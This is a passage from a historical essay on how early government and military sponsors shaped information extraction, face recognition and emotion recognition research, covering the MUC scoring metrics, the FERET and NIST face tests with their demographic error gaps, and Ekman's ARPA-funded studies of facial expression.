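| 3. Type of incident | bombing | bombing | correct |
| 4. Category | terrorist act | terrorist act | correct |
| 5. Perpetrators: individuals | "two masked men" | blank | missing |
| 6. Perpetrators: organisation | "Red Dawn Front" | "Red Dawn Front" | correct |
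| 7. Confidence about the organisation | accused by authorities | reported as fact | wrong |
| 8. Physical target | "bank" | "bank" | correct |
| 9. Number of physical targets | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 10. Type of physical target | financial | financial | correct |
| 11. Human target | "Juan Rojas" | "Juan Rojas" | correct |
| 12. Number of human targets | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 13. Type of human target | security guard | security guard | correct |
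| 14. Nationality of target, if foreign | blank | Peru | spurious |
| 15. Weapon | does not apply to bombings | does not apply | not counted |
| 16. Location | Peru: Lima: Miraflores | Peru: Lima | partly correct |
| 17. Effect on physical target | some damage | some damage | correct |
| 18. Effect on human target | injury | blank | missing |

The answer key has 15 entries that count. The system made 14, of which 10 are correct and one, the location, earns half a point because it leaves out the neighbourhood. That gives 10.5 points:

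recall = 10.5 / 15 = 70%

precision = 10.5 / 14 = 75%

For the 1992 round the organisers combined the two figures into a single number, the F score, which they took from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on document retrieval. Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, give the formula as

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where P is precision, R is recall, and β is the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 the two matter equally, and the system scores 2 × 0.75 × 0.70 / (0.75 + 0.70), or 72.4%. With β = 2, which suits an analyst who fears missing something, it scores 70.9%. The formula also rewards balance. A system with 50% on both measures has an F score of 50% when β = 1, but one with 20% recall and 80% precision has only 32%. Chinchor and Sundheim wanted this effect because it discouraged developers from improving one measure at the expense of the other.

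Like the word error rate, the score does not account for how serious a mistake is, so the imaginary system lost as much for reporting a police accusation as fact as for getting the date wrong by a day. The F score with β = 1 is now standard in much of language processing, including work with no connection to intelligence agencies. Its wide use is weak evidence of naval influence, though, because the organisers borrowed it from document retrieval and it suits many tasks.

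### Pressure towards shallow methods

The contests changed how researchers built their systems. SRI entered the 1991 round with a program called TACITUS, which was designed to interpret the whole text. It had the highest precision of any entrant, but it needed 36 hours to process 100 articles, so its builders could rarely test improvements and its recall was mediocre. For 1992, Hobbs and colleagues built FASTUS, which searched for trigger words such as "hostage" and then for 95 patterns such as "killing of [human target]", and ignored nearly everything else. FASTUS processed 100 articles in under 12 minutes and was among the leaders after three and a half weeks of development. Grishman's group at New York University likewise gave up full grammatical analysis in 1995 because it was too slow for a contest with a month of preparation.

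Shallow methods had not always scored better. In 1991 the best systems that analysed grammar beat those that did not, although Sundheim warned that many entries were too immature for firm conclusions. Speed mattered because each group had to adapt its system to a new subject before a deadline. By 1993 Sundheim and Chinchor worried that groups were fine-tuning their systems for one subject instead of working on the hard problems of language.

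DARPA shared the concern and strongly encouraged three new tests of deeper understanding for the 1995 round. All three caused problems when volunteers tried to label articles for them, and the organisers kept only coreference, which means working out which phrases refer to the same thing. Here the format of the contests affected the field in a way that the sponsor itself tried to correct.

### The planning meeting of December 1993

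By then the forms had become a burden. Most groups had spent six months on the 1993 tasks, and much of their work was useless for any other subject. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. People found the forms difficult too. When four analysts filled them in for English texts about joint ventures, the best result was 82% recall and 84% precision.

In December 1993 DARPA called a meeting of seven researchers, with Grishman as chair, and six government representatives to plan the next round. One of their goals was to find a part of the technology that would be immediately useful, work on almost any subject, and soon run automatically with high accuracy. Names were a good candidate because they filled many of the slots whatever the subject. So the committee defined a separate "named entity" task, in which a system marks every name of a person, organisation or geographical location.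 The final version also covered times, sums of money and percentages.

The task is harder than it sounds. In one sample sentence from the *Wall Street Journal*, "Martin Puris" is a person but "Ammirati & Puris" is the firm he runs. Even so, most systems in the 1995 test had recall and precision above 90%, and the best had 96% recall and 97% precision. Sundheim (1996), in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, called the identification of names "largely a solved problem" and reported that the best result was comparable to human performance. However, the test used only 30 articles, all from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the same round, the best system for extracting events, in this case changes of company executives, had only 47% recall and 70% precision.

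The documents therefore indicate that researchers and officials chose the three categories together, for practical reasons, after several years of work on naval messages and news. They do not show that the military imposed the categories on the field. The researchers and officials thought the categories were largely independent of subject, but Grishman already knew of a subject for which they were unsuitable.

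### The hospital alternative

Grishman had entered the field through hospital records. In *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, a lecture for a lifetime achievement award, Grishman (2025) describes joining a project at New York University under Naomi Sager, who had earlier worked as an electronics engineer at a cancer centre. Sager wanted to extract medical facts from hospital discharge summaries.

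Sager's method derived its categories from the texts instead of starting with a fixed list. It drew on the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that a specialised field has its own "sublanguage", in which words fall into classes according to the words around them. In radiology reports, "film", "X-ray" and "scan" belong to one class because they appear in similar positions, as in "X-ray of chest shows fibrosis" and "scan of chest was normal". That class can become a column in a table of results. Reports from another specialty would produce different classes and columns.

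Before the conferences began, the Naval Research Laboratory approached Grishman and his colleagues, after they had presented their medical results, with reports of equipment failures. These resembled hospital records, because a machine breaks down and is repaired much as a patient falls ill and is treated. The researchers adapted their medical system, which turned text into tables, to the naval reports.

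The two lines of work separated when DARPA began funding text research in the mid-1980s. New York University formed a new group, Proteus, for the DARPA work, while Sager continued with medicine, funded by the National Science Foundation and the National Library of Medicine. Fifty-nine sites eventually took part in at least one of the seven conferences. The DARPA line grew faster, and money was probably not the only reason. Grishman recalls that before the conferences it was hard to compare systems and therefore to tell whether anyone was making progress. Hospital records are also confidential, which makes them harder to share with competing teams than news articles.

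In the lecture, Grishman says that more varied subjects would need "a larger or at least different set of names". Chemists write about chemicals, and biologists about species, proteins and genes. The sentence "aspirin reduced fever in patients with influenza" names no person, organisation or place, so a program limited to those classes would find nothing in it. A doctor would want the drug, the symptom and the disease.

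Biomedical researchers therefore did not keep the three classes, which were nearly useless for their work. They also had their own sponsors and an older tradition to draw on. But they did adopt the contest format. In BioCreative, a series of public tests that began in 2003–04, systems had to find gene names in scientific abstracts and were scored by precision, recall and F. One of its founders, Lynette Hirschman, had measured the difficulty of the terrorism task for the 1991 conference. The evaluation method spread further than the categories, probably because only the method suited the new subject.

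### Names and events after the conferences

The three name classes lasted in work on news. In 2003 the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning ran an influential test that kept persons, organisations and locations and added a fourth class, "miscellaneous", for other names. The three classes lasted largely because they suit news, much of which is about people, organisations and places. If the field's first funders and uses left a mark here, it is that researchers treat these classes as the natural starting point for any text.

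The sponsors' interests are easier to see in the choice of events. Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), the government programme that followed the conferences, ran from 1999 to 2008. It aimed to cover news more generally, including politics and international affairs, and later worked in English, Chinese and Arabic, the same languages as DARPA's EARS speech programme. Nearly half of the 33 types of event in its 2005 task concerned justice or conflict. Thirteen were about justice, from arrests and trials to extraditions and pardons, and two were about conflict (attacks and demonstrations). The rest included births, marriages, bankruptcies and appointments.

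Grishman says the designers wanted events that occurred often across a wide range of news stories. That cannot be the whole reason, because the list had no type for football matches, earthquakes or medical discoveries, which are all common in newspapers. A government's interest in tracking people and organisations would explain the list better, though Grishman does not mention this motive.

Researchers have since built datasets with many event types that were not on ACE's list, at least where they could pay for new labels. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, cites datasets of emails, life events in conversations, medical imaging reports and Chinese military news.

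### Old forms and new models

Researchers still use the terrorism articles, though the programme that collected them has ended. NIST distributes them, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) keeps a copy online as *muc3*. For *MultiMUC* (2024), researchers translated the 1992 version into Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, Korean and Russian. They also tested ChatGPT on it after showing the model only a few completed examples, which they believed nobody had tried before on this kind of form. In *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026), Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues tested newer language models on the English and translated articles.

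Zubillaga and colleagues explain that the field had turned to single sentences because they were simpler and easier to label, and that it returned to whole documents as systems improved. Few datasets had forms for whole documents, so researchers went back to the one from 1992. Doing so required no special interest in Latin American terrorism. The cost of labelling a new dataset explains the revival at least as well as loyalty to the original task does.

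Intelligence agencies have also continued to pay for similar data. Zubillaga and colleagues ran further tests on BETTER, a dataset from a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. It covers terrorism, protests, corruption and migration, as well as epidemics and natural disasters. As with telephone speech, continued funding could explain why the subject has survived, so its survival is not evidence that the first funders left an imprint.

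Language models have removed much of the technical reason for using a fixed set of categories. In 1993 most groups needed six months to adapt their systems to a new form, and in 1995 the organisers allowed four weeks. A user can now describe the slots in written instructions, so a chemist can ask for solvents and a historian for ships and cargoes.

The models do not always follow such instructions well. Zubillaga and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, the guidelines for each dataset but no completed examples. It scored 19.84 out of 100 on MultiMUC and 27.95 on BETTER. Qwen3, a model with freely available weights, scored 14.65 on MultiMUC when it filled in each form once. When the researchers had it fill in each form 64 times and kept the version that agreed best with the others, it scored 16.56. Choosing the best of the 64 using the answer key would have given 35.32,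 so the model often produced a much better form than the one it would normally return.

These scores are not comparable with those of the 1990s, because the researchers used a newer metric. Some of the lost points may also reflect the conventions behind the answer key. Under the 1991 rules, for instance, a bomb dropped from an aircraft counted as an "attack" and not as a "bombing", so a model could describe such an incident accurately and still put it in the wrong category. Users can therefore abandon the old categories more easily than researchers, who need an answer key to show that a method works and often have to use one that an earlier sponsor paid for.

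## Face recognition: mug shots, intelligence agencies and government tests

Face recognition software compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The first known attempt to build it, in the early 1960s, used police mug shots, and its client was a front company for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Sixty years later, the US government still tests such software on mug shots, now of 12 million people. Companies have since brought their own photographs and purposes to the field, but police and border agencies have remained customers throughout. This makes it hard to tell whether the field still reflects its first funders and uses or is responding to continuing demand.

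### A book of mug shots

Woodrow Bledsoe (1963), in *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, proposed a study of whether existing technology could recognise people from sharp photographs that all showed the face from the same angle. Bledsoe worked at Panoramic Research and addressed the proposal to the King-Hurley Research Group, which a 1978 Washington Post article and a 1979 book identified as a CIA front. By March 1964 he had moved on to the harder problem of photographs that varied in angle and lighting. He concluded that recognising a large number of people by machine was "beyond the state of the art".

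*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of how researchers have evaluated face recognition, says that Bledsoe's test imitated a detective's work. The program had to find a suspect in a book of mug shots, using a separate photograph of that person. It represented each face as a list of distances between features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The computer could not find these features itself. *FRT in ‘Bloom’* (Taylor, 2024) describes how Bledsoe and his collaborators traced them by hand with a stylus on an electronic tablet. They used 22 measurements and a collection of 2,000 mug shots, and could process only about 40 pictures an hour.

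The program's score was the number of guesses it needed to reach the right person, divided by the number of faces in the book. If the suspect came 20th out of 2,000, the score was 1 per cent, and a detective could look at 20 photographs instead of an average of about 1,000. The score makes sense only if somebody will check the candidates.

It is less certain that the CIA chose this task. In 2014 the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had the reports, and King-Hurley also bought and sold small aircraft, so the company's involvement reveals little about what the agency wanted. Mug shots were also convenient, because the police already had thousands of portraits in a standard pose with names attached. Bledsoe's later work more clearly served the police. New York State recruited him to solve "the mug-file problem" for a computerised criminal-justice system. Taylor writes that Bledsoe's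 method never detected faces automatically there, but helped to standardise mug shots for computer files.

### One comparison or ten million

Researchers still divide face recognition into two tasks. Verification compares two photographs, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the picture in the passport. Identification searches for the face in a new photograph, called the probe, among a collection of known people, called the gallery. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides identification into closed and open searches. In a closed search, the person is certain to be in the gallery, so the program only has to rank the candidates. In an open search, the person may be absent, so the program must also be able to report that nobody matches.

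Modern software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as a match. For one set of results, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each program's threshold so that this rate is 0.00003, or three in 100,000. If a search makes a separate comparison with every person in the gallery, then for somebody who is not in it

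expected false candidates = false match rate × gallery size

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(gallery size)

| People in the gallery | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 300 | almost 100% |

A program that lets three impostors in 100,000 through a passport gate would produce about 300 false matches in a single search of ten million people. To keep the chance of even one false match to 1 per cent, it would need a false match rate of about one in a billion.

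These figures are only a guide. NIST warns that some search programs do not make separate comparisons, so the formula does not apply to them. NIST also measures the rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are easier to confuse than two people chosen at random, so a mixed gallery would probably produce fewer than 300. Police can cope with many false candidates if an officer looks only at the top 20 and treats none of them as proven, but a gate that opens automatically cannot.

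### The Army's test

In the early 1990s most researchers photographed their own subjects, usually fewer than 50, and had no reliable way to compare their recognition programs. The Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which began in 1993, gave them a shared collection of photographs and a common test. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) state in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* that its primary mission was to "assist security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". A Defense Department programme against the drug trade funded FERET through DARPA, and the Army Research Laboratory ran the work. Defence and law enforcement staff jointly assessed 24 proposals, and five groups won contracts to develop programs. FERET's purpose is therefore much better documented than that of Bledsoe's project.

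The programme concentrated on two situations. One was an electronic mug book, in which an officer submits a surveillance photograph, sees the 20 most similar faces and makes the final decision. The other was picking out a few people, such as suspected terrorists at an airport or staff allowed through a door, from a large number of strangers. Phillips and colleagues also listed cash machines, driving licences and welfare fraud as possible applications, but did not design the tests around them.

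A team led by Harry Wechsler at George Mason University photographed volunteers. The volunteers signed a release form, removed their glasses, sat in front of a roll of plain paper and turned their heads towards marks on the wall. Each set included two frontal pictures with different expressions, as well as profiles and angles in between. By March 1995 the collection had 8,525 images of 884 people, some of whom had come back months later. The staff also darkened and shrank some images, and reversed the contrast of people's clothes to detect programs that relied on clothing instead of faces. The pictures looked more like mug shots than the surveillance photographs in the first scenario did.

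Some people had asked about the mix of ages, races and sexes in the collection. Phillips and colleagues answered that the key issue "at this stage of the program" was performance on a large number of individuals.

In the August 1994 test, government officials took the images to each laboratory on tape, watched the program run, and removed the images afterwards. The main gallery had 317 people, and there were 770 probes. For each probe, a program returned its 50 best matches in order, and the organisers calculated how often the right person appeared among the first one, two, ten and so on. Like Bledsoe's score, this measures how far down a list an officer would have to look. For example, the University of Southern California's program put the right person in its top ten for 43 of 50 probes (86 per cent) from a different photography session.

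The airport scenario needed a different score. The organisers used a gallery of only 25 people and 305 probes, 204 of which showed people who were not in the gallery. They plotted the share of strangers who set off a false alarm against the share of gallery members the program correctly identified. A cautious program would raise few false alarms but miss many gallery members.

FERET was soon widely used. More than 50 researchers had access to its images by May 1996. Raji and Fried found that FERET was the most cited of the face datasets they surveyed, with 8,126 citations.

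### From volunteers to government files

According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the agency followed FERET with a series of tests of commercial products, starting in 2000. Raji and Fried report that the first round used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people, and the 2013 round used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Photography sessions could not supply so many faces, so NIST turned to pictures that government agencies already held, including mug shots and visa photographs. The stated aim changed little; NIST says the vendor tests help the US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology.

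The tests now fall into two groups, one for recognising people and one for other face analysis, such as estimating age. The search test described by NIST (2021) included a mug-shot gallery of 12 million people and comparisons of visa photographs with pictures from border crossings and kiosks. Other current tests cover twins, masks, paperless travel and "morphs", which blend two people's faces into one picture.

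FERET's two situations are still recognisable in the scoring. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends a score based on rank for police investigations, where people review the candidates, and one based on a threshold for boarding an aircraft or entering a building, where nobody reviews them. This continuity is not good evidence of an imprint, because a tester with no connection to the Army would probably also need separate scores for a long list and an automatic decision. The mug shots are not good evidence either because, as with telephone speech, the sponsor still needs them.

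The best programs now make very few errors on good photographs. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST result in which a program searched 12.4 million visa photographs for matches to border pictures and missed only 0.13 per cent of the people it should have found. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells such systems, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mug-shot searches, including one against 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The same month Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading verification programs were converging, so developers now competed more on difficult pictures and on differences between groups. In October NIST began to require a minimum verification score from new entrants to its search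 test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

### Who gets the false matches

The question that FERET put aside became a major subject of testing in 2019, when NIST compared nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million images. NIST found that rates of false positives, in which a program wrongly matches photos of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches varied much less. In *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, Price (2019) highlights a search of 1.6 million FBI mug shots that produced more false positives for African American women, which could lead to false accusations.

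Not every program had this fault, and the fairest ones were also among the most accurate. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, stresses that six suppliers of search programs had undetectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. This is a good reason not to treat the gaps as inevitable, but a police force may have bought a program that still has them.

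Some programs still produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. On NIST's 2025 leaderboard, one program's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. For another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of such a gap can come from the gallery, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. This gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are with women from the same region, adjusting for group size lowers the gap for East Asian women from about 200-fold to roughly 60-fold and raises the gap for West African women from about 19-fold to roughly 50-fold. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent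 demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that differences persisted in the verification test too.

NIST suggests that one cause is a shortage of some groups in developers' training images. The makeup of FERET's volunteers can hardly explain that shortage today, because developers now train on far larger collections. Raji and Fried note that testers reported differences by sex and age as early as 2002.

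But government files limit what NIST can measure. The border records behind the leaderboard list a person's country of birth but not ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as France, Britain and the United States. The leaderboard therefore has no figure for African Americans, whom the 2019 study could examine because it also used American mug shots.

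### Photographs from the web

Raji and Fried surveyed face datasets from 1976 to 2019. They report a total of 133, although the numbers in their table add up to 120. Most early datasets came from photography sessions, which were expensive but let researchers ask for consent and control the lighting. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contained more than 13,000 pictures from the web, with varied poses, expressions and backgrounds. Many larger web collections followed, and researchers often stopped asking for consent. The average dataset grew from about 11,000 images in the decade after FERET to 2.6 million after 2014.

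As a result, agencies lost their advantage as owners of large collections of faces. Facebook trained its DeepFace program on four million of its users' pictures, and in 2014 the program reached 97.35 per cent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, close to human performance. Government testers also used online pictures, and from 2015 NIST and IARPA ran a challenge with pictures of celebrities.

The task changed much less than the data. DeepFace still had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Raji and Fried conclude that the field's police and military history has shaped its data, its metrics and "certainly the definition of tasks". They have good evidence for government datasets, whose sponsors often stated their purposes. The claim is harder to support for Facebook, which had its own reason to match faces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that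 the algorithms useful for surveillance also tag people in social media photographs. Facebook's researchers were aware of the earlier work when they chose the task, but almost anyone who wants to put names to faces would need to match photographs. Some other tasks, such as labelling emotions, had a different source, and for that one researchers reused pictures from psychology.

### From papers to patents

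In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) looked beyond face recognition to computer vision as a whole, the branch of AI that interprets images. They collected more than 19,000 papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a later version of the study in 2025, and a Nature Asia press release (2025) gives the same main figures.

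The team first read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In this sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, a category that included homes, offices and streets. Most dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts (71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents). Only 1 per cent of each dealt exclusively with something other than people. The rest used general terms such as "images" or "objects".

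Such terms can hide the fact that a method finds people. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, argued in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to ignore what the work could do to people. A more innocent reason for the language is that the same method often finds both people and chairs, but readers still have to work out for themselves that it finds people.

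For the full collection, the team counted a paper as linked to surveillance if at least one patent citing it contained a word from a list. By this measure, the share of patent-cited papers linked to surveillance rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s, and the number of linked papers rose more than fivefold.

The list includes "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but a patent for a robot hand could still count. Papers cited by more patents also have more chances to count. If 30 per cent of patents contained a listed word for some harmless reason, a paper with one citing patent would count 30 per cent of the time, and a paper with five would count 83 per cent of the time.

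The fivefold increase comes mostly from growth in the number of patented papers, which rose about 3.5 times, from 664 to 2,327. The share linked to surveillance rose about 1.6 times, and the two changes together give an increase of about 5.5 times. The hand-read sample is more convincing because people judged what each document was about, but it covers only the later years, so it cannot show a trend.

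A patent link shows that a later patent cited a paper, but not who shaped the research, who paid for it or what its authors intended. For example, a hospital might fund a method for finding the edges of tumours, and a camera company might later cite it in a patent for tracking shoppers. A funding link, as with the robot Shakey, shows who paid for the research but not what anyone did with the results.

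To test for an imprint, researchers would need to identify who funded the early papers, then compare what became of those papers and of similar work with other backers. Kalluri and colleagues write that computer vision has military and police roots, but they take this from earlier histories, including Raji and Fried's. The rise in surveillance they found fits poorly with an imprint. If the first sponsors had set the field's direction, the share of surveillance work would probably have been high from the start, and its later rise would still need another explanation.

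### More than one origin

Taylor argues that face recognition combines parts from many places and periods, and he objects to any history that begins with Bledsoe. One part was Alphonse Bertillon's 1879 system for recognising repeat offenders by their measurements, which Bledsoe in effect computerised. Another part came from colonial India, where the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis devised a way of measuring similarity in 1936, partly to classify castes and racial groups.

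Mahalanobis's measure gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. Suppose candidate A differs from the probe by 4 millimetres in the distance between the eyes, B differs by 6 millimetres in the width of the mouth, and both otherwise match it. By ordinary distance, A is closer. But if eye distance usually varies by 2 millimetres and mouth width by 6, perhaps because people smile, then A is two units away and B only one, so B is closer. The full formula also allows for features that tend to vary together.

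Taylor writes that face recognition systems still use this measure. Its long history doesn't show that colonial ideas about caste carried over into face recognition, because the formula works just as well on data about crops or weather. Taylor also writes that a trial at the 2001 Super Bowl, which compared spectators with police mug shots, led NIST to create its vendor tests, but NIST had already held the first one in 2000.

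His broader objection is sound. The CIA cannot have invented the search for suspects among police records, which was decades old when Bledsoe sent in his proposal. But Bertillon and Bledsoe were both trying to help the authorities identify people, so the longer history makes any single funder look less important and police work look more important as a first use.

Commercial demand is a strong rival explanation for the field's later growth. Cameras are cheap, people photograph one another constantly, and a face can unlock a phone or a front door. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the face recognition market was worth $7.73 billion in 2024. Companies would have had good reasons to analyse pictures of people even if no intelligence agency had funded the research. The patent counts cannot separate commercial demand from police and military demand, because the same word list includes "advertisement"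 and "purchase" as well as "prison" and "army".

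## Emotion recognition: from a defence grant to advertising tests

Emotion recognition software labels a picture of a face with a word such as "anger" or "happiness". Most of the lists it chooses from go back to six emotions that the American psychologist Paul Ekman studied in several countries in the late 1960s, with money from ARPA. Government tests of face recognition can check answers against a record of who is in each photograph. Emotion tests have no equivalent record, so their answer keys usually come from people who looked at the faces and said what they saw.

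### What ARPA paid for

Ekman (1993) recalls in *Facial Expression and Emotion* that when he began studying facial expression in 1965, few psychologists thought there was much to learn from it. The anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell and others held that each culture had its own expressions, much as it had its own language. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins thought instead that evolution had given everyone a small number of emotions, each with its own facial pattern. According to Knatz and Coamhánach, who interviewed the historian Ruth Leys about this research, Tomkins's first list had eight: interest, surprise, joy, anger, fear, distress, disgust and shame.

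ARPA's contract with Ekman ran from August 1966 to August 1971. In his final report to the agency, *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, Ekman (1972) lists four aims: to determine whether any facial expressions are universal, to develop a way to measure expressions, to explore how gestures differ between cultures, and to compare expressions with heart rate and skin resistance. Ekman wrote this list after he had his results, but he still presented universality as an open question. In a later book, *Emotions Revealed* (2003), he explains that ARPA had cancelled a controversial project abroad and needed to spend the money on something harmless. The official in charge, whose wife was Thai, wanted to know which parts of nonverbal communication were universal and which varied. Ekman says he expected to find that culture determined most nonverbal communication.

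Crawford (2021) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* that the grant let Ekman begin studies "to prove universality". Ekman may have come to want this, since he took up Tomkins's theory and used Tomkins's photographs, but there is little sign that ARPA wanted it. The final report gives the military benefit in one sentence, about teaching emotional expression and recognition to personnel who deal with other cultures. It then lists six other uses, including research on psychiatric patients, television violence and brain damage in children. ARPA seems to have let Ekman decide what was interesting, as with Feigenbaum's early grants.

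### Stories and photographs in New Guinea

People in Japan or Brazil might have learned American expressions from films, so in 1967 Ekman went to the highlands of Papua New Guinea to study the Fore, who had seen few Westerners and little Western media. At first he asked people about photographs of faces through translators, and Crawford reports that he compared this to pulling teeth. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces results from 1969 in which Fore participants chose one of six emotion words for each photograph. Between 82 and 99 per cent chose the expected word for happiness, depending on the language of the test, but only 29 to 44 per cent did so for disgust.

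Ekman and Friesen (1971), in *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion*, used an easier method. A Fore assistant read out a short story, and the participant pointed to the photograph that matched it. In the anger story, a man is angry and about to fight. In the fear story, somebody is alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig stands in the doorway. Vaninetti (2023), in *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, counts 189 adults and 130 children with little Western contact. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two.

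| Story | The two wrong photographs | Adults who chose the expected face |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | surprise, disgust | 90% |
| Anger | sadness, surprise | 82% |
| Sadness | anger, fear | 81% |
| Disgust (a bad smell) | sadness, surprise | 77% |
| Surprise | fear, disgust | 71% |
| Fear | sadness, disgust | 87% |
| Fear | surprise, sadness | 28% |

An adult who guessed would be right a third of the time, so most of these results are far above chance. But the last two rows show how much the results depend on which wrong answers were offered. Across all versions of the fear story, adults chose the expected face about 75 per cent of the time when there was no surprised face among the choices, and about 41 per cent when there was one.

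Forced choice, in which people must pick from a short list, raises agreement in two ways. The first is lucky guessing. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest guess among n photographs, then

share correct = k + (1 − k) / n

For sadness, 81 per cent of adults chose the right photograph from three, and 85 per cent of children chose the right one from two when the other face was angry. By this formula, both scores correspond to about 70 per cent who knew the answer, although according to the textbook chapter children seemed to do better than adults. The second way is elimination. A child who recognises only smiles can still match a sad story to a sad face if the other photograph shows a smile.

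The new method also avoided some real translation problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement over 1969 came from better understanding and how much from having fewer answers to choose from. Elimination can't explain everything either, because some of the parallel studies Ekman cites, by the psychologist Carroll Izard, let people describe the faces in their own words.

Another objection concerns the photographs. For the 1969 study, Ekman's team searched 3,000 pictures for those that showed "only the pure display of a single affect", as Campolo reports in *Labels and Emotions*, a history of this psychology's connection to machine learning. Leys considers the method circular because the researchers assumed that the faces they chose expressed basic emotions free of culture, then used them to show that such expressions exist. This criticism is a little too strong, since the Fore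 could have disagreed with the researchers and sometimes did. But the selection removed mixed expressions before the experiment began, so the results could not show how often real faces are mixed.

### From six emotions to one label per face

Ekman's next project could have taken software in another direction. In 1971 he, Friesen and Tomkins published a scoring technique that tied movements in three regions of the face to the six emotions. They had worked out many of the links by looking in a mirror and at each other. Other scientists soon found expressions it did not cover. In 1978 Ekman and Friesen replaced it with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes what the muscles do and leaves the emotion for a later step. Each visible movement, or action unit, has a number. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A trained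 coder records a broad smile as 6 + 12, and a separate dictionary translates this into joy.

The coding was slow. After a 1992 workshop with computer scientists, sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Ekman estimated that one minute of video took an hour to code and that coders needed about 100 hours of training. At that rate, coding the faces of 1,000 people watching a 30-second commercial would take 500 hours. The workshop's report suggested automating the work with a neural network. In its simplified example, a photograph of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 numbers, the network turns these into a label, and the network is adjusted slightly after each error until its answers improve. The researchers lacked a large collection of labelled faces.

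Campolo argues that Ekman's experiments suited machine learning unusually well. Ekman's participants saw a photograph and chose a label from a short list, as a classifier does. Later collections such as Cohn-Kanade included FACS codes, but attaching one word to each picture took far less work. FER-2013, built for a machine-learning contest in 2013, contains nearly 36,000 small greyscale images of faces from web searches. Each is labelled with one of Ekman's six emotions or "neutral".

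Suppose that a photograph shows a father leaving his daughter at university. His cheeks and the corners of his lips are raised in a smile, but the inner ends of his eyebrows are raised too, as they often are in pictures of sadness. Ten people label the picture, and six choose happiness and four choose sadness. A dataset with room for one label stores "happiness", just as it would if all ten had agreed. Two programs now give their estimates:

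| | Happiness | Sadness | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people | 60% | 40% | |
| Program A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 |
| Program B | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |

The penalty is the usual one for training classifiers, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the stored label. Program A reproduces what people saw, but its penalty is about 50 times as large as B's, so training pushes it towards B's false certainty. A test that counts only the top answer would mark both programs correct. If the father mainly feels pride, no label on the list fits.

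Researchers could already record such a face with FACS, which would list the raised eyebrows along with the smile. In a study of ten cultures that Ekman and colleagues published in 1987, participants also rated how strongly each of seven emotions appeared in a photograph, so the father could have scored high on two. The list of emotions was less fixed than it looks. The seventh, contempt, had shared a category with disgust in the 1969 study. Ekman and Friesen later separated them, although in 1975 they had suggested that contempt might be learned and specific to certain cultures.

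### Airports and advertisements

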